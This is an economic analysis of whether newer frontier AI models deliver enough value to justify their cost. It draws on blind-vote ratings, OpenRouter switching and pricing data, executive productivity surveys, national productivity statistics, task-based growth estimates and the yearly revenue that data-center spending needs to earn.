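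Heavier use also raised costs. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while code changes per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company was therefore paying more than ten times as much for AI per code change.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while the company was working toward its target. Developers who used AI did not clearly gain more than those who didn't after any of these releases. But by the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. If a new model helped everyone at once, for example through better AI reviews, the benefit would not show up in this comparison.

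## Do users notice the difference, and do they pay for it?

Companies that can't measure what a new model adds to their output still have to decide whether to switch to it and how much to pay. Their choices show roughly what they think the improvement is worth. People also show this when they choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote each.

### Blind votes

Arena, a website for comparing AI models, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a rating for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes. If one model's rating is d points above another's, it should win this share of the votes between them:

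share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives two models with equal ratings a 50% share each, and it gives a model with a 100-point lead a 64% share. The next table applies the formula to the everyday chat ratings that Arena (2026) published on November 22.

| Model | Rating | Share who would prefer it to Fable 5.2 | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 54% | $0.05 |
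| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 51% | $0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | – | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | 50% | $0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,498 | 49% | $0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 41% | $0.01 |

On average, users have no preference between Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, although the newer model scores about eight points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For everyday chat, the upgrade's main benefit is that it halves the cost. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has a rating of 1,503, so even several upgrades have barely changed how often people prefer Anthropic's answers.

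A small lead can hide a large improvement on a few requests. Gemini 4 Carbon would win 54% of votes against Fable 5.2 if users slightly preferred it on every request, or if they had no preference on 93% of requests and always chose it on the other 7%. A vote doesn't record how much better the answer was, and a voter may not notice that a well-written answer is wrong.

Voters also have biases unrelated to the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in one kind of comparison, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena adjusts for both biases, but an imperfect adjustment could matter when the gap is only four or five points.

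Preferences are clearer when people ask for a working product. In June, Arena (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,654 for building websites, against 1,593 for GLM-5.2, an open model (one whose developer lets anyone download and run it). Fable 5 would win 59% of votes between the two, at 11 times the price per token. (Tokens are the chunks of text, usually short words or parts of words, by which developers charge for a model's use.)

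Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows a wider gap. Fable 5.2 ranks eighth in everyday chat but leads the coding index by 107 points. The formula for votes may not apply here, because Arena's agent ratings draw on what users do during a session, such as downloading a file, objecting or asking again. Still, a model can be well ahead in programming without standing out in conversation.

### GPT-5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

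GPT-5 set a record on the capabilities index in August 2025, but its reception was mixed. OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT at launch, and so many users complained that the company soon restored it for paying customers. Some of them were probably attached to a familiar model. But Arena's voters don't know which model they are judging, and Arena still ranks a March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st for everyday chat, ahead of GPT-5 at 113th. The ranks don't show how large the gap is.

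Opinions of the late-2026 models depend heavily on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and considers Opus 5.5 the better editor. He recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, very complex or long tasks. He cites its large gain on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, as evidence that it can do work that was previously impossible.

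Anthropic similarly recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and the sciences. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token, so Anthropic might recommend it more widely if it were clearly better at everything. But a company short of computing power would also have reason to steer easy work to a smaller model.

The most enthusiastic users tend to be people who run agents for hours. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens. Its staff built a dozen tools, four of which replaced software they had been paying for. They estimated that the model cost $6 an hour to run, based on 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens, and compared this with $200 to $1,000 a day for a junior engineer.

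That comparison understates the cost of using the model. The staff often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which would cost about $120 to $300 an hour, and the estimate leaves out the time people spent directing them. OpenAI had also given the testers generous usage limits. Their experience is good evidence that heavy users notice the improvement, but weaker evidence of what they would pay for it.

### How fast buyers switch

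Much of the public evidence on what customers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They can switch models by changing one line of text, so those who want a better model can move almost at once.

Users often notice the difference and pay for it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) looked at three releases and found that demand for an improved model rose quickly and settled within a few weeks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed several hundred model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although its price had not changed.

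A frontier version's share of revenue typically fell by half within 12 weeks of its launch period and by 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Revenue itself fell by only 8% for the median version still on sale, because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year.

Users switch faster for some uses than for others. The next table combines these results with average scores from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a benchmark index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

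| Use | Time for a frontier version's share to halve | Average score of the models used, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 0.51 |
| Science | 15 weeks | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 37 weeks | 0.37 |
| Translation | no decline | 0.32 |

Programmers use the most capable models and replace them fastest, while people who need translations keep using older and weaker ones. Translation users probably switch more than the data indicate, because new models are still gaining users there for most of their first year. The pattern makes more sense if a better model helps much more with some tasks than with others. If buyers were only following fashion, it would be hard to explain why they switched models four times as fast for programming as for trivia.

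Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Claude 4 Sonnet likewise drew most of its early use from 3.7 Sonnet and cost nearly the same. Customers got a better model for about the same money, and Anthropic gained little extra revenue at first, though it may have kept customers who would otherwise have left. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, seemed to attract new use without taking much from other models. A lower price can therefore expand the market more than a higher benchmark score does.

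### How much more buyers pay

In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that higher-scoring models cost more on average. Each extra point on a 100-point version of the index was associated with a price about 4% higher, so a ten-point lead would correspond to a price almost 50% higher. But the score alone accounted for only 10% of the variation in prices, and models with similar scores could differ in price by a factor of 100. Open models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same score.

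Customers' sensitivity to price helps show what they would pay for a better model. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%. Zhang and colleagues estimate about −0.7 for a typical model, so a 10% price rise would reduce its use by about 7%. Demirer and colleagues estimate about −1.1, but they compare companies that sell access to the same open model. A customer who switches between these companies loses no capability, so customers are probably less willing to switch when it means leaving a model they like.

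The elasticity estimate of −0.7 may be too close to zero. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A company facing that elasticity could also increase its profit by raising its price. It might keep its price low to gain more users now, which is how the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* interprets current pricing.

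Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a fairly small improvement in capability is worth a noticeable price difference to these customers, about half of whose use is programming. They measure capability in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the models on the market differ. An advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share of use by about 15, so a tenth of that advantage would increase it by about 30%. The developer would have to cut the model's price by about a third to gain as much, or by about 18% if customers are twice as sensitive to price as the estimate suggests.

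Even so, most use goes to cheaper models. Tunguz, a venture investor, calculated in *model release exhaustion* that about 84% of tokens among OpenRouter's top models in August 2026 went to models behind the frontier. Six models handled 80% of the volume at an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. Tunguz put their performance at about 77% of the frontier's.

Expensive models account for a larger share of spending than of tokens. If 16% of tokens cost $20 per million and the other 84% cost $0.50, the expensive 16% would account for 88% of spending. But Tunguz also cites data from the business payments company Ramp, which show that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Ramp customers' Anthropic tokens and 11% of their Anthropic spending.

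*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that price had fairly little effect on demand overall. Companies with critical tasks paid high prices, while hobbyists moved to cheap models. Use has since shifted toward cheap models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%, although total use of those models was still rising. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

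### What a task costs

Amplifying (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Meta's Muse Wonder costs half as much, at $4 and $20, and has a slightly higher rating for everyday chat.

The price per token can be misleading because some models use many more tokens than others. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index of difficult tasks. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, even though both cost up to $50 per million tokens written.

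Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Claude Fable 5 at $2.75 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored within a point of it, at $1.04. If a customer's time is worth $30 an hour, Fable 5 had to save about three and a half minutes more per task than Sol to justify the extra $1.71. It could more easily save that much time on an hour's work than on a short email.

For some customers, an even cheaper model will do. In an August chart described by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 3 cents per task, while the models that scored higher cost between 40 cents and $3. At the other extreme, O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites a cost of $26.54 per task and an average time of 45 minutes. To justify that cost, a task has to be worth nearly an hour of a $30-an-hour worker's time. Artificial Analysis revises its tests from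 time to time, so costs from different months may not be comparable.

Investors often argue that an expensive model can be cheaper per finished task because it needs fewer attempts. PitchBook's *anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) concludes that a model at a quarter of the price isn't cheaper if it needs three attempts, but by PitchBook's own formula, those three attempts cost 25% less than one attempt at full price.

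The argument is stronger if it includes the user's time, as in the image-editing example. If checking each attempt takes $5 worth of time, one $4 attempt with the better model costs $9 in total, while three $1 attempts with the cheaper model cost $18. PitchBook also points out that a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again. The cheaper model may therefore need more attempts than its average success rate suggests.

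### The falling price of a given ability

People who don't need the best model also benefit from progress, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the cost of reaching the same score on science, mathematics and programming tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The paper attributes a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

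Other estimates vary widely. Demirer and colleagues report that the lowest price for GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly thirtyfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get a lower figure, partly because they count all the tokens a model uses to complete a test. A newer model may cost less per token but use far more tokens.

A small test by Kryukov and Petrov (2026) shows the effect of a single release. They gave each model 63 attempts at programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a set of tools for building websites. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 57 times for $146. Its successor, Fable 5.1, succeeded 58 times for $75, so the cost per success fell from $2.56 to $1.29. Someone who compared only the success rates would have missed this improvement.

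Cheaper models can get close to the same result. Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that, in an August round of the tests, OpenAI's small Luna model solved 89% of the tasks for $2.34 when given more time to think. Fable 5.1 later solved 92%, at about $25 per pass through the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that prices fall mostly because new models arrive, not because developers cut the prices of old ones. After adjusting for quality, the price of using AI fell by about 71% a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17%. Customers therefore received most of the gain as better models instead of lower bills. This is some of the strongest evidence that customers value improvement, though some may have switched to newer models only because their software changed the default.

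The same process reduces what a seller can earn from its existing products. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month to have a model sort its mail, a job that never gets harder. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, an equally good model will do the job a year later for $100 to $200 a month. If the company switches, it saves at least $800 a month, and the original seller loses the full $1,000. To keep the same revenue, the seller has to find five to ten times as much work at the new price or offer something better that the customer will pay more for.

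Demand grows as prices fall, but perhaps not fast enough to raise revenue in the short run. With an elasticity of about −1, extra use roughly offsets the lower price and revenue stays flat. Demirer and colleagues think the whole market's demand is less elastic than that, at least in the short run, but that companies may find many more uses over several years. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, though part of this growth came from new customers and better models.

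Developers of frontier models also can't count on lower running costs to protect their margins. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed level of ability became cheaper, but the cost of running the best models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were larger and wrote more before answering. The economists at Toulouse expect customers with valuable tasks to stay with premium models and those with low-value tasks to move to open ones. The developers' best response would be to cut prices for customers whose tasks fall in between.

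### What users gain beyond the price

A purchase shows that a customer values a model at least as much as its price, but not how much more. To estimate the difference, called consumer surplus, economists sometimes ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without a product for a month. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to Americans in 2024, beyond what they paid.

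The estimate depends on people knowing what they would do without AI, which is hard to imagine when they use it every day. It also compares having AI with having none. To value an incremental gain, a survey would have to ask how much money people would accept to go back to last year's model.

Zhang and colleagues do consider the value of an improvement, but only for businesses that buy access on OpenRouter. When a developer improves its model, buyers gain something they don't pay for, and rivals lose profit as customers leave them. If the rivals lose more than the buyers gain, developers have too much incentive to compete on improvements, because part of their reward comes at rivals' expense. In the paper's model,

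rivals' lost profit / buyers' unpaid gain = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the developer's share of the market and s₀ is the share of alternatives that earn no profit, such as open models sold at cost. If both shares are 20%, the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 75%, which matches the paper's estimate of three quarters. For every $100 that buyers gain without paying, rivals lose $75. The other $25 is a benefit to society that no developer collects, so developers invest too little in improvement.

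This conclusion follows largely from the model's assumptions. The ratio is below one whenever the alternatives have any share of the market, so this version of the model can never show overinvestment. It also assumes that rivals don't change their investment in response, leaves out pollution and other harms to people outside the market, and doesn't put a dollar value on the gain.

### Who benefits, and who buys from habit

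Votes, reviews and sales all suggest that programmers, people with hard technical problems and heavy users of agents gain most from a better frontier model. People who use AI for ordinary conversation, trivia or translation gain little from the latest release, but they benefit when older abilities become cheaper. Token prices are a poor guide to how important the work is. Demirer and colleagues found that legal users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million tokens sent, while people working on search-engine rankings paid $1.40.

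OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or similar apps don't appear in its data. A company with a carefully tested system will probably switch more slowly. Chat app users may switch on release day without choosing to, because the app's developer changes the default. Subscribers who pay a flat fee have no reason to choose a cheaper model until they reach their usage limit.

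Habit can keep customers with an old model or an expensive one. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service up to mid-2025, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. In 2025, open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance, yet closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would have been worth about $25 billion a year. Some customers of closed models may have overpaid out of habit, while others may have paid for reliability, privacy or support, which benchmarks don't measure.

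Fashion could have the opposite effect and make improvements look more valuable than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested whether brand popularity explained their results by allowing each developer's appeal to vary from quarter to quarter, and the estimated effect of capability changed by only 5%. But a developer's newest model is usually its most capable, and the study's main estimate doesn't adjust for a model's age. The estimate may therefore include customers who switched because a model was new, without checking whether it did their work better.

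## Do the gains show up in company results and national statistics?

If better models save people time and companies buy them within weeks, productivity (output per worker or per hour of work) should eventually rise. Executives can report how it has changed in their own companies, and government statisticians measure it for the whole economy.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used some form of AI, 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year.

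The survey could easily have missed small gains. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. The researchers counted a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% may well have answered "no impact". If the firms of all the 89% who gave that answer had gained that much, the average gain would be about 0.7% instead of 0.3%.

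Many of the firms had also barely started using AI. Only 41% used language models to produce text, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey's three years began around the launch of ChatGPT and ended before any 2026 model was released, when models were at their weakest.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or by 2.3% in the United States. Their past forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment have been accurate, but those covered ordinary business only one year ahead. Even looking three years ahead, 60% expected no effect from AI.

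In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found larger gains. They surveyed nearly 750 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, mainly through a quarterly survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. They asked the executives directly how AI had affected productivity, and also calculated the effect from what the executives said AI had done to revenue and headcount. For example, if AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and reduced its headcount by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain is about 1.5%.

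| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The difference between the two measures may explain much of the disagreement between the surveys. At least a quarter of the finance chiefs reported a gain in output per worker for 2025, but only 9% of the American executives in the larger survey reported any effect on sales per employee. The implied measure, which is closer to sales per employee, shows gains at no more than a quarter of the finance chiefs' companies.

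Baslandze and colleagues think the two measures differ mainly because revenue takes time to catch up. In all four industry groups they compare, the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied for 2026, which would fit a one-year delay. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' expectations, so they show only that executives believe the revenue is coming.

Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Or the gain may be real but go to customers. Suppose a consulting firm charges $1,100 for a report that takes 20 hours of work at $50 an hour. AI cuts the work to 18 hours, and competition pushes the price down to $990. Customers now pay 10% less, but the firm's revenue per hour worked is still $55 and its profit is still 9.1% of revenue.

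The same problem affects an argument by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that profit margins outside the big technology companies have not risen. Slok's firm sells investments, but his point is a reasonable one to raise with anyone who buys shares expecting AI to make ordinary companies more profitable. Flat margins are much weaker evidence that AI is useless to those companies' customers.

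A company's spending on AI can also pay for itself without noticeably changing its accounts. The median company in the finance chiefs' survey had revenue of $46 million, and the median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000. A company with both figures would spend 0.08% of its revenue on AI. Cost savings of that size would cover the spending, but no survey of this kind could detect them. Large companies planned to spend more, with a median of $300,000, and a few very large budgets raised the average across all companies to $8.3 million.

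### The national figures

National statistics can pick up gains that go to customers, because statisticians adjust output for changes in prices. If the consulting firm's reports get cheaper but no worse, its output has not fallen, and that output takes fewer hours to produce.

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). An annualized rate is how much output per hour would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. The actual growth from a year earlier was 2.4%.

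These figures change considerably as new data arrive. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) puts the government's first estimate of the quarterly rate at 3.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the first estimate of the rise over the year at 2.1%. The figures changed because economic growth was revised sharply upward. The yearly figure moved by 0.3 percentage points in about five weeks, as much as the three-year gain from AI in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

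Measured productivity growth also depends on which periods are compared. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reports growth of 2.2% for 2025, comparing the average for the year with the average for 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The 0.6-point difference is as large as the whole gain from AI that the finance chiefs' answers imply for 2025.

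There is some reason to think AI's gains show up in national statistics. Companies have been producing more while hiring little. Reuters reports an average of only 63,000 new jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, as might happen if AI were doing work that new employees would otherwise have done. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked another strong quarter, a year earlier, to heavy business investment in AI.

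But that investment doesn't show that AI was helping its users. A data center counts as output while builders are putting it up, whether or not anyone uses it. Construction also adds to hours worked, so it raises output per hour only if it produces more per hour than the average job.

The recent rise in U.S. productivity growth began before many businesses used AI. Growth began to speed up at the start of 2023 and then averaged 2.7% a year, according to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old when the speedup began. Just 5% of American businesses used AI in February 2024, rising to 18% by December 2025, according to a government survey cited by Yotzov and colleagues. Yet CME Group's figures show that productivity grew faster in 2024, at 3.0%, than in 2025. Something other than AI must have caused much of the early rise, and it may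 still be raising productivity growth.

Economists can also explain the recent figures without AI. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), they point to strong consumer and business spending and slow labor force growth. AI could be one reason companies are hiring less, but more than 90% of the executives in the larger survey said it had not affected employment at their firms.

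Surveys differ on how much of productivity growth AI could account for. If AI added 0.1% a year, that would be about 1/27 of recent productivity growth. If it added 0.6% in 2025, that would be more than a quarter of that year's growth. Normal revisions and swings in the data are large enough to hide either amount.

### From one task to a whole economy

Economists also estimate AI's effect from the bottom up, starting with how much it saves on particular tasks. Many use Hulten's theorem, which holds that the economy's gain from a small improvement equals the share of total costs it affects multiplied by the percentage saved on those costs. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and software makes it 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.2% of its costs and can use the freed resources to produce about 0.2% more.

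Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to estimate the gains from AI over ten years. The calculation, first published in 2024, has four inputs:

- About 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them.
- About 23% of those are worth automating within ten years, once the cost of doing so is taken into account.
- On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labor costs, the average of the early results for call-center staff and writers.
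- Labor makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

Multiplying them gives about 0.7%. The published paper estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over the decade, which would be almost impossible to see in the national figures.

Two of these inputs now look low. The 27% comes from trials of models that are several years old. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a company may have to build its own system. A language model subscription costs little to try. The estimate also covers only savings on existing tasks, not the value of new products.

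Merali applied the same framework to the results of the trial with consultants, analysts and managers and arrived at a gain of about 20%, some 30 times as large:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The first and last numbers are Acemoglu's. The middle one, a 175.1% rise in productivity on the affected tasks, is Merali's. Merali started from the finding that people with AI earned 81.3% more per minute and assumed that each later year of model progress would cut the time per task by another 8%. After five years of progress, the midpoint of the decade, productivity would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.751 times that of someone working without AI.

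But Hulten's theorem requires the cost saving, which can't be more than 100%. Someone who works 2.751 times as fast needs 36.4% of the original time, a saving of 63.6%. Using that number in the formula lowers the gain to about 7.2%.

Merali also leaves out the share of tasks worth automating, reasoning that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's pay. That is a fair reason to raise Acemoglu's 23%, but leaving the factor out treats every exposed task as worth automating. Companies also have to pay for training, checking and reorganizing, which can easily cost more than the model.

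The starting point of 81.3% is also doubtful, because average time in the trial fell only from about 27 minutes to 25. The next table shows the results of making these changes one after another.

| Version of the calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With the cost saving in place of the productivity rise | 7.2% |
| Also counting only 23% of exposed tasks as worth automating | 1.7% |
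| Also starting from average time instead of pay per minute | 1.0% |

If Merali's starting point is right but some exposed tasks aren't worth automating, the gain should therefore be between 1.7% and 7.2%. It could be higher if AI also speeds up research or leads to new products, which Merali mentions but leaves out of the estimate.

The formula also gives a rough value for one year of model progress. At the start of Merali's projection, an 8% cut in the remaining time saves about 0.5% of the economy's costs if companies automate every exposed task, and about 0.1% if they automate 23% of them. By the fifth year, an 8% cut saves about 0.4% and 0.08% respectively, because less time is left to save. These values depend on the 8% figure, and some of that 8% may come from having AI at all rather than from having a newer model.

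When better models can do new tasks, they change a different part of the formula, the share of tasks exposed to AI. If that share rose from about 20% to 30%, with the same 63.6% saving on each task, the economy would gain another 3.6%, or 0.8% if only 23% of the added tasks were worth automating. In this calculation, extending AI to new tasks can add as much as several years of speed improvements on the old ones.

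### Why similar inputs give different answers

Tamkin and McCrory's 17% estimate for Anthropic's Claude chatbot is based on similar numbers, an 80% cut in time on 11% of work. An 80% cut makes people five times as fast at that work, and METR gives the calculation as 0.11 × ln(5).

This formula differs from both versions of Merali's. It assumes that when AI makes a task cheaper, people do enough more of it to keep its share of total spending constant. The next table shows the results of all three formulas for both sets of inputs.

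| | Merali | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs or wages affected | 11.3% | 11% |
| Speed on those tasks | 2.75x | 5x |
| Share × cost saving | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| Share × logarithm of speed | 11.5% | 17.7% |
| Share × rise in productivity | 19.9% | 44% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for a small improvement. If people work 8% faster, the cost saving is 7.4%, the logarithm gives 7.7% and the rise in productivity is 8%. When people work several times as fast, the three formulas give very different results.

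The three results correspond roughly to METR's three measures of uplift. The cost saving is the right measure if the economy keeps doing the same mix of tasks. The logarithm allows for people doing more of the tasks that have become less expensive, with each extra task worth less than the one before. The rise in productivity values every extra task at what it would have cost to do by hand. Merali's 20% is best read as an upper limit on the gain from these inputs, because it values Cadillac tasks at that full cost.

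Failed tasks reduce the estimate further. Suppose Claude saves 80% of the time when it succeeds, but one attempt in three fails and the person then does the whole task by hand. The average time is 53% of the original instead of 20%, and the gain to the economy falls from 17.7% to about 7%. If a better model fails only one time in six, the gain rises to about 11%. So if people already use AI for a tenth of all work, making it more reliable can add several percent to output even if it does no new tasks.

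Other economists' estimates cover most of the range between Acemoglu's and Merali's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, cited by Baslandze and colleagues, use a framework like Acemoglu's and find a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, estimated 1.5 points a year in 2023. The 2.3% that American executives expect over three years is about 0.75 points a year. Over ten years, that rate would add up to nearly 8%, not far from Merali's corrected figure, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

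### Are the gains late?

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth sped up in the 1990s. Later research that Baslandze and colleagues cite suggests that computers helped most in industries where firms had reorganized production. Defenders of AI spending expect AI to follow a similar pattern.

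The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Suppose a company with 100 employees produces 100 units a year, then has five employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity drops by 5%. The company now has better procedures and trained staff, but statisticians mostly don't count these as output. The next year, all 100 employees return to their usual work and produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 14% from the year before, although the redesign has raised it by only 8% from its original level.

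AI may be following the same curve. The American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI had losses before gains. Companies are also paying for some of the necessary changes. In a smaller follow-up survey of 183 finance chiefs, large companies expected to put 31% of their 2026 AI spending into developing their own systems, and 55% into subscriptions, services and training.

Frequent model releases could shorten the dip or prolong it. A company can benefit from a new model without another redesign if the model fits into its existing procedures. But a company that rebuilds its procedures for every release may never have time to benefit from the new ones. Models set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index much more often than most companies can reorganize.

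Skeptics can point out that Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2017, when they argued that AI was missing from the productivity statistics because new technologies take time to spread. AI was very different then, so the argument may be right this time even if it was of little use in 2017. But anyone can explain a missing gain by saying it will come later, so it helps to ask what each side should expect to see.

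The finance chiefs' survey offers an early test of the delay explanation. The finance chiefs expected AI to raise revenue per employee by 1.8% in 2026. If their year-end answers imply a gain near that, the explanation will be much more plausible. If they again report gains of 2% or 3% while revenue and employment imply only 0.6%, then either they are overestimating AI's effect or their customers are getting the benefit.

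A stronger test would follow the same companies for several years. If the gains are merely late, companies that reorganized around AI early should at first fall behind similar companies and later overtake them, which they won't do if there is little to gain. Comparing users with non-users at a single date can't show which is true, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive companies are more likely to use AI, and many of them were probably more productive before they adopted it.

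If the gains are merely late, they should also appear first in the industries that use AI most. The finance chiefs' answers fit this so far, with an implied gain in 2025 of about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing and construction. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of 0.3%, compared with 3.6% for the business sector as a whole. This is consistent with AI helping mostly in offices, but one quarter is weak evidence, and manufacturing also has problems unrelated to AI.

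### Newer models or more users?

Even a clear rise in productivity from AI wouldn't show how much newer models had added, because use has grown while the models have improved. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and the time their executives spent using it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

National figures can't show whether a rise in the average gain from AI comes from better models or from more firms using AI. Suppose half of all firms use AI and each gains 1% from it, so the average gain across all firms is 0.5%. If the average rises to 0.72% a year later, it could be because 60% of firms now use AI and better models have raised the gain to 1.2% each. It could also be because 72% of firms now use AI and each still gains 1%, in which case the newer models have added nothing.

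To tell these cases apart, researchers would need companies that already used AI heavily before a release and didn't change how much they used it afterward. New releases brought AI users no clear extra gain at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but that company doesn't quite qualify because its use of AI was growing too.

Better models may also be one reason more companies use AI. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of the companies that had not invested in AI in 2025 said the technology was too immature, while 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it. The share of companies investing was set to rise from 59% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. If a company starts using AI only because a new model is good enough, its whole gain from AI is due to the improvement, including the part an older model could have provided.

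## What return does the investment need, and can incremental gains supply it?

Company accounts and national statistics can't yet show how much newer models add to output. Another way to judge the investment is to calculate how much revenue it needs. Skeptics argue that new data centers need hundreds of billions of dollars a year from customers, and that a year's model improvements are worth less than that to users. They add that competition lets sellers keep only a small part of that value, and that rivals catch up before a new model has earned back its cost. Arithmetic can test these claims, although several of the inputs are guesses.

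### What the assets have to earn

Buying an asset with a limited life is like taking out a loan that the owner has to repay before the asset wears out. If the asset costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a return of r a year, it must bring in

yearly charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The four largest spenders plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. If investors want a 10% annual return and the assets last six years, they must receive about $170 billion a year. In the first year, $74 billion of that is their return and $96 billion repays part of the original cost.

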